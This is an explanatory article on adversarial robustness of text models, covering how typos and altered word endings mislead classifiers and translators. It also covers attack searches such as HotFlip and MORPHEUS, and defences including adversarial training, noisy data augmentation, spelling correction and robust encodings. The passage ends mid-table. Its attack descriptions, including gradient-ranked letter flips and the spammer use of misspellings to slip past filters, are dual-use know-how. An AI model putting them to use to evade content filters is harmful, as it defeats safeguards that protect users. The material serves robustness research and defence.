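# Adversarial training and input-side defences for text models: what it costs to train on perturbed examples, and what the alternatives offer

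## How altered text misleads a language model, and where a defence can act

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more reliable by training it on altered inputs that make it fail, paired with the right answers. Researchers developed the method mainly on images and began applying it to text in the late 2010s. In text, a typing error or a wrong word ending can change a model's output even though a human reader hardly notices it. A small change like this, which leaves the meaning clear to a human, is called a *perturbation*. Training on perturbed text helps, but it adds examples that cost money to generate and train on. Other defences leave the training set unchanged. They repair the text before the model reads it, or represent words so that perturbations make little difference.

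Most people who write perturbed text do so unintentionally. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time!*, put second-language speakers at two-thirds of all English speakers, more than 700 million people, and such speakers often vary their word endings. So do speakers of dialects such as African American Vernacular English and Colloquial Singapore English, for whom these endings are not errors. Hurried typists also make slips, in everything from search queries to chatbot prompts. Other people misspell on purpose. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, describe spammers and abusive posters who disguise a word so that an automatic filter misses it but the recipient can still read it easily. The operator of a spam filter therefore has to worry about the worst misspelling anyone can find, while a translation service for second-language speakers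 mostly has to handle ordinary variation, so a defence that is good enough for one can be useless for the other.

### What a changed letter does to the input

Most language models process text as units called tokens rather than as letters. A *tokeniser* cuts the text into tokens, and the model looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The usual kind is a *subword* tokeniser, whose vocabulary holds whole words and word fragments. What goes into the vocabulary depends largely on frequency in a sample of text, so a common word tends to get its own token, while the tokeniser splits a rare string into pieces.

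*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "doctor", which is a single token in most of the tokenisers it lists. Swapping the last two letters makes the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o split the word into "doct" and "ro", and that of Meta's Llama 3.2 split it into "do", "ct" and "ro". The model then receives vectors for fragments that also appear in unrelated words, instead of the vector that held what it had learned about doctors. Sometimes a fragment is a word with its own meaning. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) cites "youneg", a typo for "young", which is split into "you" and "neg".

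In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) corrupted text at matched rates and found that replacing characters disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting whole words. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the others intact, whereas changing a character makes the tokeniser split the whole word again.

A large model can undo some of the damage that fragmentation causes. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that models given text split into single characters rebuild representations of the whole words internally and rely on them to answer. The words in that experiment were spelled correctly, however, whereas a typo changes the spelling as well as the way the word is split. Failures also occur without fragmentation. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a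 question about the number of days in a week, 6 of their 14 models answered incorrectly, although both words exist as tokens.

Word endings cause a different problem. "Go" and "went" are both common, as are "take" and "took", so a tokeniser is likely to give each word its own token, and nothing in the tokens shows which words are forms of the same verb. Even when two forms share most of their spelling, a tokeniser may split them differently. *Mind Your Inflections!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "danced" split into "dance" and "d" but "dancing" into "danc" and "ing", which leaves the model with two apparent stems for one verb. The paper's example words were all encoded as single units by the two common tokenisers its authors checked, including that of BERT, the Google language model used in many of these experiments. The model then has to learn from its training text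 alone that the forms belong together, and most of that text is Standard English, in which the non-standard uses are rare.

### Perturbations that someone has searched for

A *character-level perturbation* inserts, deletes, substitutes or swaps letters, as in "missprell" or "mispsell" for "misspell". An *inflectional perturbation* replaces a word with another of its grammatical forms, such as "returned" for "return". In one example from Tan and colleagues, the question "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" becomes "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" A question-answering model answered "2018" to the original but gave no answer to the altered version. To preserve the meaning, Tan and colleagues allowed only forms of the same part of speech, so the noun "duck" could become "ducks" but not "ducking".

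Many perturbations do no harm, but an *adversarial example* is a perturbed input chosen because it makes a particular model fail. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that filed a news item about the Soweto township marking its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimism" under world news with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier file the item under science and technology with 95% confidence. Such changes barely affected human readers. The median accuracy of hired crowd workers fell from 87.49% on the original texts to 85.71% on the altered ones. The classifier had no subword tokeniser, so removing subword tokens does not by itself prevent these failures. It computed a vector for each word from its letters, and a single wrong letter could move that vector close to those of unrelated words.

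How an attacker finds a harmful letter substitution depends on their access to the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients. The *loss* measures how wrong the model's output is, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. Ebrahimi and colleagues represent each letter as a row of zeros with a single 1, so that replacing one letter with another is a step in a known direction. One run of the model and one gradient computation are then enough to estimate how much every possible substitution would change the loss. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to try each candidate. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, finding the most harmful single substitution by exhaustive search takes nearly 14,000 queries.

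Searching over inflections takes far less computation, because an English word usually has fewer than five. This is why MORPHEUS, Tan and colleagues' search program, is a black-box attack. It goes through the nouns, verbs and adjectives of a sentence in order, tries the available forms of each, keeps the one that raises the loss most, and stops once the model fails.

### Three accuracies

A claim that a model is robust can mean several things, and Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, define them carefully. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ a text with the right answer $y$, $B(x)$ the set of all allowed perturbations of $x$ (including $x$ itself), and $a$ a search method that picks one member of that set. Then

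$$\text{clean accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

$$\text{attack accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(a(x))=y]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})=y]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. For robust accuracy, an example counts as a failure if any perturbation in $B(x)$ makes the answer wrong.

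Attack accuracy can be higher than robust accuracy but never lower. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 messages correctly, and a search finds a harmful typo for 30 of those 90. Its attack accuracy is 60%, and the *attack success rate*, the share of initially correct examples that the attack turns into errors, is one third. If a more thorough search breaks another 20 messages, robust accuracy was at most 40% from the start. Most experiments still measure attack accuracy because a text has too many allowed versions to check them all. With only 20 allowed spellings per word, a ten-word sentence has about ten trillion versions.

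### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what adversarial training tries to achieve. In notation that suits text, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)} L(\theta,\tilde{x},y)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D$ for the distribution of examples and $L$ for the loss. It is easiest to start from the inside. For each text, find the allowed version on which the model does worst. Average those losses, and adjust the parameters to make the average as small as possible. Ordinary training is the same thing without the inner maximum. The appeal of the formula is that a loss close to zero would rule out success for practically every attack within $B(x)$, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

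For images, the inner search is manageable. An attacker can nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, pull the result back into the allowed range, and repeat. Mądry and colleagues started this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together. This suggests that a single run comes near the maximum loss, though it doesn't prove that nothing worse exists.

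The gradient procedure used to alter images does not carry over directly to text. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts, and that a discrete input has no gradient to follow. Nothing lies between the letters "r" and "s", so a small step from one towards the other ends at a vector that belongs to no letter. The HotFlip method avoids this problem by using the gradient only to rank real substitutions, so it only estimates which one would work best. With subword tokenisers, changing one letter can alter both the identity and the number of the tokens, and gradients at the old tokens are a poor guide to the new ones. Jones and colleagues call the image procedure incompatible with subword tokenisation.

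Developers therefore approximate, and the approximations differ in what they cost:

- *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) minimises the loss on each clean example plus the loss on an adversarial version of it, with equal weight on both, and uses a cheaper attack to produce that version.
- Running a full search at every training step is too expensive, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). The commonest practice is to attack a normally trained model and add the resulting adversarial examples to the training set.
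- *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) distinguishes such *discrete* training, on altered texts, from *continuous* training, which perturbs the word vectors directly. Continuous training needs no linguistic rules, but perturbed vectors may not resemble anything a real typo produces.

Two related methods require less computation. *Data augmentation* adds randomly perturbed copies of the training examples without searching for the most damaging changes. *Adversarial fine-tuning* takes an already trained model and trains it a little longer on a set enlarged with perturbed copies. All these methods use a limited search, or none, instead of finding the true worst-case loss, so a stronger attack may still succeed. Some researchers instead compute an upper limit on that loss, which provides a guarantee, but Jones and colleagues judged those limits too loose to be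 useful for a model like BERT.

### Three places to defend, and an argument about cost

All the methods so far change the training set, so they don't slow down the finished model. But Jones and colleagues object that each new task needs its own compute-intensive training, even when the typos are the same. Sperduti and Moreo argue that the enlarged set over-represents the kinds of misspelling its makers thought of, and that no set can cover all combinations of letters.

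*Input correction* puts a separate component in front of the task model to detect or repair perturbed words. According to Tao and colleagues, spelling correction and similar clean-up remain the dominant approach in production. The appeal is that developers can train one corrector and use it with many models. However, the task model has to work with whatever the corrector passes on, including its mistakes. Correction can also remove evidence of who wrote the text. For example, the typo "allñow" suggests a Spanish keyboard, which could help identify the author.

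The remaining option is a *robust encoding*, a fixed way of representing words that gives a word and its perturbed versions the same or nearly the same code. "Go" and "went" might share a code for the verb, with a separate symbol for the tense. Correction and encoding are both *input-side defences* because they act on the text before the task model processes it. An encoding needs no search for adversarial examples, but its designers must decide in advance which differences between words to discard. If an encoding gave every sentence the same code, perturbations would have no effect, but the task model could not distinguish one sentence from another.

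In *Mind Your Inflections!*, Tan and colleagues argue that encoding also requires less computation than earlier defences. Those defences, they write, either add adversarial examples to the training data or train a new model to identify and correct perturbations, and both significantly increase the computation needed to make a model robust. Their own encoding splits an inflected word into its base form and a grammatical symbol, and "does not enlarge the dataset". Developers fine-tune the model for its task as they would have anyway, but use encoded text.

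There are reasons to doubt that this claim holds in general. The same group had already shown that adversarial fine-tuning can take a single extra pass through the enlarged training set, which requires much less computation than retraining from the start. A corrector can be reused, so the training computation per task falls with each task it serves. The encoding also adds computation whenever it is used, because a program must tag each word's part of speech and the encoded sentences are longer, though in English always less than twice as long. Comparing computation is also of limited use if the defences protect against different things. Splitting off word endings does not correct a misspelling such as "doctro", and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that misspellings make the tagger less accurate.

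## Training on misspelled text

*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) was the first to apply adversarial training to text. It used the procedure developed for images on word vectors and left the spelling unchanged, because vectors, unlike letters, can change by small amounts. A year later, other researchers were training on actual misspellings, first random ones and then ones chosen by a search.

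### Perturbing the vectors

Write $s$ for the word vectors of a text laid end to end, $y$ for its correct label and $\hat\theta$ for the model's current parameters. The perturbation is

$$r=-\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s\log p(y\mid s;\hat\theta)$$

The gradient $g$ points in the direction in which the correct label gains probability fastest. The minus sign reverses that direction, and the scaling gives every perturbation the same length $\epsilon$. The model then learns from both $s$ and $s+r$, with a new $r$ at every step because the parameters have changed. The training set stays the same size, but learning from $s+r$ takes another forward and backward pass, which roughly doubles the computation per step. A model could make $\epsilon$ irrelevant by learning very large vectors, so Miyato and colleagues rescale the vectors to a fixed mean and variance.

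On a standard set of film reviews, the classifier's error rate fell from 7.39% to 6.21%. Replacing $r$ with random perturbations reduced it only to 7.20%. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so it hardly changes the loss.

Those are errors on clean reviews, and Miyato and colleagues said they were not proposing a defence, because the vector $s+r$ corresponds to no actual words and an attacker presumably cannot access the vectors anyway. They wanted to reduce overfitting. In *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017) perturbed letter vectors as well as word vectors and improved tagging accuracy in all 27 languages they tried, by about a quarter of a percentage point on average. But on English newspaper text, accuracy on words absent from the training data, as misspelled words usually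 are, fell from 92.25% to 92.01%.

### Random misspellings

In *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) trained German-English translation models on clean text, then trained them further on a mixture. Half the sentences in the mixture were clean, and half had swapped, replaced or scrambled letters. Researchers usually call such random perturbations *noise*. On scrambled words, the model that read its input letter by letter improved from 5.4 to 20.0 BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. It lost almost nothing on clean text. The model with a subword tokeniser improved less, from 3.6 to 9.4, and lost 1.2 points on clean text.

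Heigold and colleagues also noticed that the kind of noise mattered more than the amount. In a grammatical tagging task, training on words with swapped letters made the model better at tagging scrambled words but slightly worse at tagging words with replaced letters.

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, examined this much more closely. They translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English, with four kinds of artificial noise:

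- swapping two neighbouring letters inside each word
- scrambling all the letters of a word except the first and last
- scrambling all of them
- replacing one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard

They also added natural errors, collecting real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' writing. They substituted a misspelling for every word in the talks for which they had found one. This altered between 40% and 51% of the words in the test texts.

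Belinkov and Bisk tested three translation systems on misspelled text, and all three broke down. The only one they tested on French, which built each word's vector from its letters, scored 42.54 on clean text, 17.42 with natural errors, 8.26 with keyboard typos and 1.71 with the letters of each word fully scrambled. These are harsh tests, since few people make a typo in every word. Running the text with natural errors through Google's spell-checker before Google Translate recovered about 5 of the 27 points lost in French and 6 of the 20 lost in German, but made the Czech translations slightly worse.

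They then retrained the letter-based model on noisy text. They called this black-box adversarial training, although nobody had selected the misspellings for the harm they did. They also replaced the clean training set with a noisy one of the same size instead of adding to it, so training on perturbed text does not have to enlarge the dataset. These are the German results in BLEU:

| Training text | Clean test | Fully scrambled | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
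|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Fully scrambled | 33.65 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.87 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural errors | 25.79 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| All three mixed | 31.29 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Training on one kind of noise almost completely repairs the damage from that kind, but it barely helps with other kinds and sometimes makes them worse. The model trained on scrambled words handled keyboard typos worse than the model trained without noise, and the same happened in French and Czech. Belinkov and Bisk found a pattern in the model's weights that may explain this. Its letter filters had settled on nearly equal weights, so it was roughly adding up the letters of a word and ignoring their order. This works for scrambled words, which keep the same letters, but a wrong letter changes the sum. A model deliberately built to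 average its letter vectors did about as badly on German keyboard typos as the one trained on scrambled words, scoring 3.34.

Robustness transferred between some kinds of noise, but only in one direction. A model trained on full scrambling scored 33.44 on simple swaps, which are a mild case of scrambling, while a model trained on swaps scored only 2.19 on full scrambling.

The mixture in the last row lowers the score on clean text by 3.5 points, and it handles natural errors less well than its score suggests. The training and test texts drew their misspellings from the same lists, so some of the misspellings in the test had already appeared in training. Without natural errors in training, no German model scored above 16 on them. When Belinkov and Bisk checked about 40 of the German errors by hand, 34% came from the sound of the word and 32% were missing letters, such as "Babysiter" for "Babysitter",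 which none of their artificial noise produced.

### From artificial typos to real ones

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) used the same three languages and similar lists of natural errors, but kept those errors out of training. Instead, they left each training word unchanged with a probability of 60%, and deleted, inserted, substituted or swapped a letter with a probability of 10% each. They drew new noise each time they used a sentence in training, so this method did not enlarge the dataset either.

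With as many natural errors as the lists allowed, the German score rose from 12.49 to 23.34, recovering half of the points lost to the errors. French rose from 11.48 to 19.43 and Czech from 16.64 to 18.91. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point. So training on artificial noise can prepare a model for real errors, which Belinkov and Bisk had not managed to show.

Most of the improvement seems to come from deletions. When Karpukhin and colleagues removed them from the German mixture, the score fell from 23.34 to 14.96, whereas removing swaps lowered it by only 0.27 points. They think deletions and insertions teach the model to handle changes in the distance between letters. A simpler explanation is that people often leave letters out, so deletion noise resembles the errors in the test. If so, the result mostly fits what Belinkov and Bisk found.

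Noisy training helps more when the text contains more misspellings. It gained 0.22 points when about one German word in forty was misspelled, and 3.39 points when about one in ten was. It would make little difference for a service whose users make only occasional typos.

Noisy training had no consistent effect on posts from Reddit. The score for English to French fell from 21.1 to 20.6, and the score for French to English rose from 23.6 to 24.1. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that such posts contain relatively few spelling mistakes. They differ from edited text in their slang, new names, emoticons and abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique", which random edits of a letter or two don't produce. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) reports some success on the same collection with noise designed to imitate social media. According to Sperduti and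 Moreo, that noise included random emoticons and extra function words as well as letter changes. Again, the gain came from making the training text more like the test text.

### Searching for the worst letter

A model's performance on random typos is a poor guide to its performance on the worst one. In 2017 Israel wrongly arrested a Palestinian after Facebook's translation system confused two words that differ by one letter and turned the Arabic for "good morning" into "attack them". To train against errors like that, a developer has to find them first, and find them again as the model changes. A black-box search would take thousands of queries for every training text.

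HotFlip made the search cheap by ranking substitutions with a single gradient computation. Let $x_{ij}$ be the row of zeros with a single 1 that represents the letter at position $j$ of word $i$. Replacing letter $a$ with letter $b$ moves the 1 from slot $a$ to slot $b$. If the loss $L$ were a straight line in these values, the replacement would change it by

$$\Delta L\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

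Each possible substitution then takes only a subtraction to evaluate. An insertion or deletion counts as a series of substitutions, because it shifts every later letter in the word.

The loss is not linear, so the estimate gets worse as changes accumulate. For a strong attack, Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recompute the gradient after each change and keep the ten most promising versions of the text at every stage, a procedure called beam search. Against a news classifier, the attack succeeded on over 90% of texts, even when they counted only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence.

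For training they took shortcuts. They computed the gradient once per text and made all the highest-ranked substitutions at the same time, up to 20% of the letters. They left out insertions and deletions, which take longer to generate. Then they attacked the trained classifiers with the full beam search, restricted to substitutions:

| Training method | Error on clean text | Attack success rate |
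|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random substitutions | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Perturbed letter vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip substitutions | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on random noise gave almost no protection against an attacker who searches. The method of Miyato and colleagues, which Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted to letter vectors, did somewhat better. Training on real substitutions did best and also reduced errors on clean text, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues called the remaining error unacceptable. They attributed it to the gap between the quick search used in training and the thorough one used in the test. Adversarial training later gave weak results on BERT too, and other researchers have since tried it with a stronger search.

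The same group applied the method to translation in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018). They changed every word of a sentence at once, each by one substitution, insertion, deletion or swap, and generated new examples for every batch in every pass through the data. Training took three times as long as usual, which is manageable for a small model but far longer than training with random noise takes.

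In return, the model was protected against more kinds of error. On German, its clean score stayed at 31.81, while its score on keyboard typos, which were not in the training data as such, rose from 10.36 to 26.23. On random edits it did as well as a model trained on them (27.38 against 27.35). On edits chosen by gradient it scored 26.51 and the other model 10.79, although the other model's test was harsher because the attack started from text that already contained random edits. Training on harder examples thus seems to protect against easier ones of the same kind. A keyboard typo is one kind of substitution, so a model that withstands the worst substitutions can also withstand typos.

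The training gave little protection against errors outside the family of edits it used. The score rose only from 4.20 to 7.75 on fully scrambled words. It rose from 17.24 to 21.72 on natural errors, partly helped by Ebrahimi and colleagues' decision to set the proportions of the four edits to match the lists of natural errors.

The model trained on Belinkov and Bisk's mixture of scrambled words, keyboard typos and natural errors had been robust to every kind of noise in its training set. When it was retested in the new comparison on random insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps, with no search involved, it scored 10.30. The best average in that comparison, 27.82, went to a model trained half on gradient-chosen edits and half on natural errors and scrambled words, which had therefore seen nearly every kind of noise in the test. Developers can always add another kind of noise to the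 training set, but only if they have thought of it.

### What is still in use

Training on random errors has lasted better than training on errors found by adversarial search. Sperduti and Moreo's 2025 survey lists eight methods that add random or imitated errors to the training data and four that use adversarial training, all from 2021 or earlier. Random misspelling appears again in a search engine component from 2022. During training, the component receives either a clean question or a misspelled version at random, and it also learns to place the two versions close together. TextBugger, one of the four adversarial methods, misspells the words that matter most to a classifier. It is now used mainly as a test, and all four misspelling benchmarks in the survey use it to generate their typos.

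Sperduti and Moreo found hardly any new methods for improving robustness since large language models arrived, and suspect that experiments on such models cost too much. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, agree that noisy training is more expensive on a larger model, but found less need for it. They estimated that if every word contained a swap, an older model trained only for English-to-French translation would lose 71 points on COMET, an automatic quality score, while GPT-3.5 would lose about 4.5 on the same task. None of the open models they tested had training designed for robustness.

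Size alone does not explain this. A multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters was nearly as fragile as the old single-pair model, while another with 1.3 billion was about as robust as a version of itself more than twice the size. Peters and Martins could not explain the difference. They also found that large language models did better than older systems on social media text. But their artificial typos were random, and HotFlip had already shown that a model's performance on random typos is a poor guide to how it will do against an attacker who searches for damaging ones.

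## Adversarial fine-tuning against altered inflections

An English verb has only a handful of forms, so a developer can hope to show a model most of them during training. By comparison, a ten-letter word has 250 misspellings that replace a single letter. In *It's Morphin' Time!*, Tan and colleagues used the results of their MORPHEUS search to build a defence that took little compute, then ran the search again on the defended models.

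### How MORPHEUS picks a word form

Checking every combination of inflections is the only way to be sure of finding the one that gives the highest loss, but it quickly becomes impractical. If five words in a question have five forms each, there are 3,125 versions. MORPHEUS instead chooses the form of one word at a time, which takes about 20 queries.

In the earlier example, "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?", the first candidate is "is". A program reduces it to its base form, "be", and generates the other forms. MORPHEUS tries each one in the question and records the model's loss. It keeps "are" and continues from "When are the suspended team scheduled to return?" "Suspended" and "team" stay unchanged, presumably because no other form raised the loss further. Then "scheduled" becomes "schedule" and "return" becomes "returned". The model now fails to find an answer, and the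 search stops.

Each change stays in place while MORPHEUS tests the next word. Tan and colleagues tried a parallel version that tests every word against the original sentence. It could run much faster, but it misses changes that do harm only in combination. On SpanBERT, a relative of BERT that does well at question answering, the parallel version lowered the score to 76.64 and the sequential one to 73.26. On translation, the two versions led to almost equal scores (20.85 and 20.57).

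Choosing inflections one word at a time can also let an early choice rule out a more harmful combination, so if the first pass doesn't make the model fail, MORPHEUS tries again from the end of the sentence. It can also use a task's own score in place of the loss, if that score changes gradually. The usual score for question answering stays at its maximum for most candidates and then drops suddenly, so it does little to guide the search. The translation score BLEU worked well enough.

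### What the search did to the models

The question-answering tests used SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. Some questions have no answer in the article, and the model should recognise these. The score is F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. For translation, Tan and colleagues used 3,003 English sentences with French translations and a large version of the Transformer, the standard design for such systems. As a baseline, they gave every noun, verb and adjective a random inflection.

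| Model and test | Clean | Random forms | MORPHEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all questions (F1) | 81.52 | 78.87 | 67.24 |
| SpanBERT, all questions (F1) | 87.71 | 85.46 | 73.26 |
| SpanBERT, answerable questions (F1) | 88.52 | 84.88 | 69.47 |
| Transformer, English to French (BLEU) | 43.16 | 30.41 | 20.57 |

SpanBERT handled random inflections well but did much worse on inflections chosen to cause errors. The translation model's score fell by nearly 13 points with random inflections and by 52% with MORPHEUS (the paper reports 56.25%, which does not match its own scores). In a sentence about Israeli warplanes, MORPHEUS changed "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox News" to "Foxes News", and the model produced a French sentence about President Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Democratic Republic of Congo. For about 1.4% of the test sentences, the altered version made the model repeat the English instead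 of translating it.

The option of giving no answer seems to make question answering more fragile. On answerable questions, a SpanBERT model trained on the older SQuAD 1.1, in which every question has an answer, lost 9 points, while the model trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost 19. Tan and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that reserving part of a model's internal space for "no answer" leaves a smaller region for each real answer, so a small change to the question can push it out of that region. Real services need to recognise questions they can't answer, so their users are more likely to encounter the fragile kind of model.

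### Would anyone write these sentences?

Tan and colleagues sampled 130 of the most damaging examples from each test and showed each one to three crowd workers. The workers saw the original next to the altered version and said who might have written the altered one: a native speaker, an experienced second-language speaker, a beginner or no human at all. They attributed about 95% of the examples to some kind of human writer. In more than 92% of their ratings, they judged the two versions at least "somewhat likely" to mean the same thing.

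Native speakers of US English were more sceptical, judging that 14% of the altered questions and 9% of the altered translation sentences were not written by a human. They attributed another 32% of the questions to beginners, and only a little over half to native or experienced second-language speakers. Changes from "is" or "are" to "am" or "been" accounted for 48% of the implausible examples.

A sentence that someone could have written may still be very rare. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that MORPHEUS finds the errors that hurt a particular model, which differ from the errors second-language speakers actually make. Yin, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, measured how much this matters. They took error types and frequencies from essays by students in Singapore, including wrong articles, prepositions and word choices as well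 as inflections. They then put such errors into test sentences, either by sampling them at their natural relative frequencies or by searching for the most harmful ones.

On four sentence-classification tasks, sampled errors flipped between 2% and 7% of BERT's correct predictions. A word-by-word search flipped between 25% and 34%, although it altered fewer words. Even the sampled errors affected about one word in seven, compared with about one in seventeen for real errors in the essays. A typical learner's errors therefore reduce accuracy much less than the MORPHEUS scores suggest. Those scores are more useful as a warning about sentences whose errors happen to mislead the model, and for translation, where random inflections alone did serious harm.

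### Sampling instead of searching

Tan and colleagues judged it far too slow to run MORPHEUS on the whole training set and train on the examples it finds, which would be the obvious defence. SQuAD 2.0 has about 150,000 questions, so at 20 queries each the search would run the model about three million times. They instead looked for a way to get similar examples without running the model.

Tan and colleagues took the altered sentences that MORPHEUS had found in the development or test data, kept those that had lowered the model's score, and counted the grammatical forms in them, such as plural nouns, past tenses and verbs in "-ing". The mix differed clearly from that of the original questions, especially for singular nouns, plural nouns and "-ing" verbs. They guessed that the models fail when a form appears in a context where it was rare in the training data. If so, training on a mix of forms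 similar to that in the altered sentences should help.

They then went through the training examples and gave each noun, verb and adjective a random form, weighted by these counts. Let $I(w)$ be the available forms of a word $w$, $t(i)$ the grammatical type of form $i$, and $n_t$ the number of times type $t$ occurred in the harmful examples. The chance of picking form $i$ is in effect

$$P(i\mid w)=\frac{n_{t(i)}}{\sum_{j\in I(w)} n_{t(j)}}$$

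If "-ing" forms were three times as common as past tenses among the harmful examples, "returning" was three times as likely to be chosen as "returned". As in the search, a noun could only become another form of the same noun. Each training example went through this process four times, giving four altered copies for every clean original. The computation grows only in proportion to the amount of text.

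Nobody checks whether a given copy hurts the model. The copies are random, although their weights come from an adversarial search, so the method is closer to data augmentation than to HotFlip's training against chosen letter substitutions. Fine-tuning took one *epoch*, a single pass through the training set, but the set was now five times as large. Retraining SpanBERT on the altered data gave no better results.

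### After one more pass

The table gives the scores before and after this extra epoch. "Old adversaries" are the altered sentences that MORPHEUS found for the original model. For the "fresh attack", Tan and colleagues ran MORPHEUS again on the newly trained model.

| Test | Clean, before | Attack, before | Clean, after | Old adversaries, after | Fresh attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, all questions (F1) | 87.71 | 73.26 | 86.00 | 84.72 | 82.41 |
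| SpanBERT, answerable questions (F1) | 88.52 | 69.47 | 86.80 | 85.17 | 82.76 |
| Transformer, English to French (BLEU) | 43.16 | 20.57 | 39.84 | 31.79 | 31.43 |

The last column matters most because adversarial examples work best against the model they were found for. Those found for BERT lowered SpanBERT's score on all questions only to 82.49, while SpanBERT's own lowered it to 73.26. A model could therefore do better on its old adversarial examples simply because training has changed it. The last column avoids this problem by reporting a fresh attack on the newly trained model. This attack lowered SpanBERT's score by 3.6 points, compared with 14.5 before the training. The translation model also improved a great deal, but the attack still lowered its score by more than 8 points, from a lower starting score.

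After three more epochs, SpanBERT's question-answering score rose to 87.08 on clean questions and 84.71 under a fresh attack, although its clean score on the answerable questions fell slightly. For translation, the clean score rose to 40.60, but the score under a fresh attack fell to 30.82.

Training on random word forms removed most of the damage to question answering, whereas training on random letter substitutions had left HotFlip's success rate almost unchanged. This is probably because a word has few inflected forms but many possible misspellings, so four random copies of a sentence cover a good share of each word's forms but only a tiny fraction of its misspellings.

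A stronger search could find more successful attacks. Yin and colleagues compared two searches on a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. A greedy search, which works word by word, flipped 31% of BERT's correct predictions. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates whole sets of changes, flipped 59%. Their attacks also used errors other than inflections, so the gap may be smaller for MORPHEUS, but the fresh-attack scores are still an upper limit on robustness.

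### Borrowed weights and lost BLEU points

Tan and colleagues took the sampling weights from the same development and test data they used to measure success, which breaks the usual rule that test data should not influence training. The effect is probably small, because only a short list of frequencies leaks, with no sentences or answers. They could easily have avoided the leak by taking the weights from one half of the data and testing on the other.

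The paper's appendix also tests a training set in which every available form was equally likely, which needs no evaluation data. After one epoch on this set, SpanBERT scored 87.12 on all clean questions and 86.03 on the old adversaries, compared with 86.00 and 84.72 when trained with the weights. On answerable questions, the weights gave higher scores, with 86.80 against 84.52 on clean text and 85.17 against 83.15 on the old adversaries. Most of the protection therefore doesn't depend on the borrowed weights, which seem to make the model less likely to reply that there is no answer. However, there was no fresh attack on the model trained with equal chances, so its robustness is less certain.

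The loss on clean text is more serious. *It's Morphin' Time!* claims in its abstract to improve robustness "without sacrificing performance on clean data", which is nearly true of SpanBERT after four epochs. But the translation model lost 3.3 BLEU after one epoch and was still 2.6 below its original score after four. Most of a translation service's users write ordinary Standard English, and they would get worse translations as a result of the change.

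Tan and colleagues did not train a comparison model on additional clean text, so their figures cannot separate the effect of the altered inflections from that of further training in general. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, included that comparison. They took four existing translation models and fine-tuned one copy of each on clean speeches from the European Parliament and another on the same speeches with errors chosen by MORPHEUS. They measured quality with COMET, and these are the results for English to Spanish:

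| Model | Clean text: trained on clean | Clean text: trained on errors | Loss from errors: trained on clean | Loss from errors: trained on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 76.20 | 75.85 | 3.92 | 0.50 |
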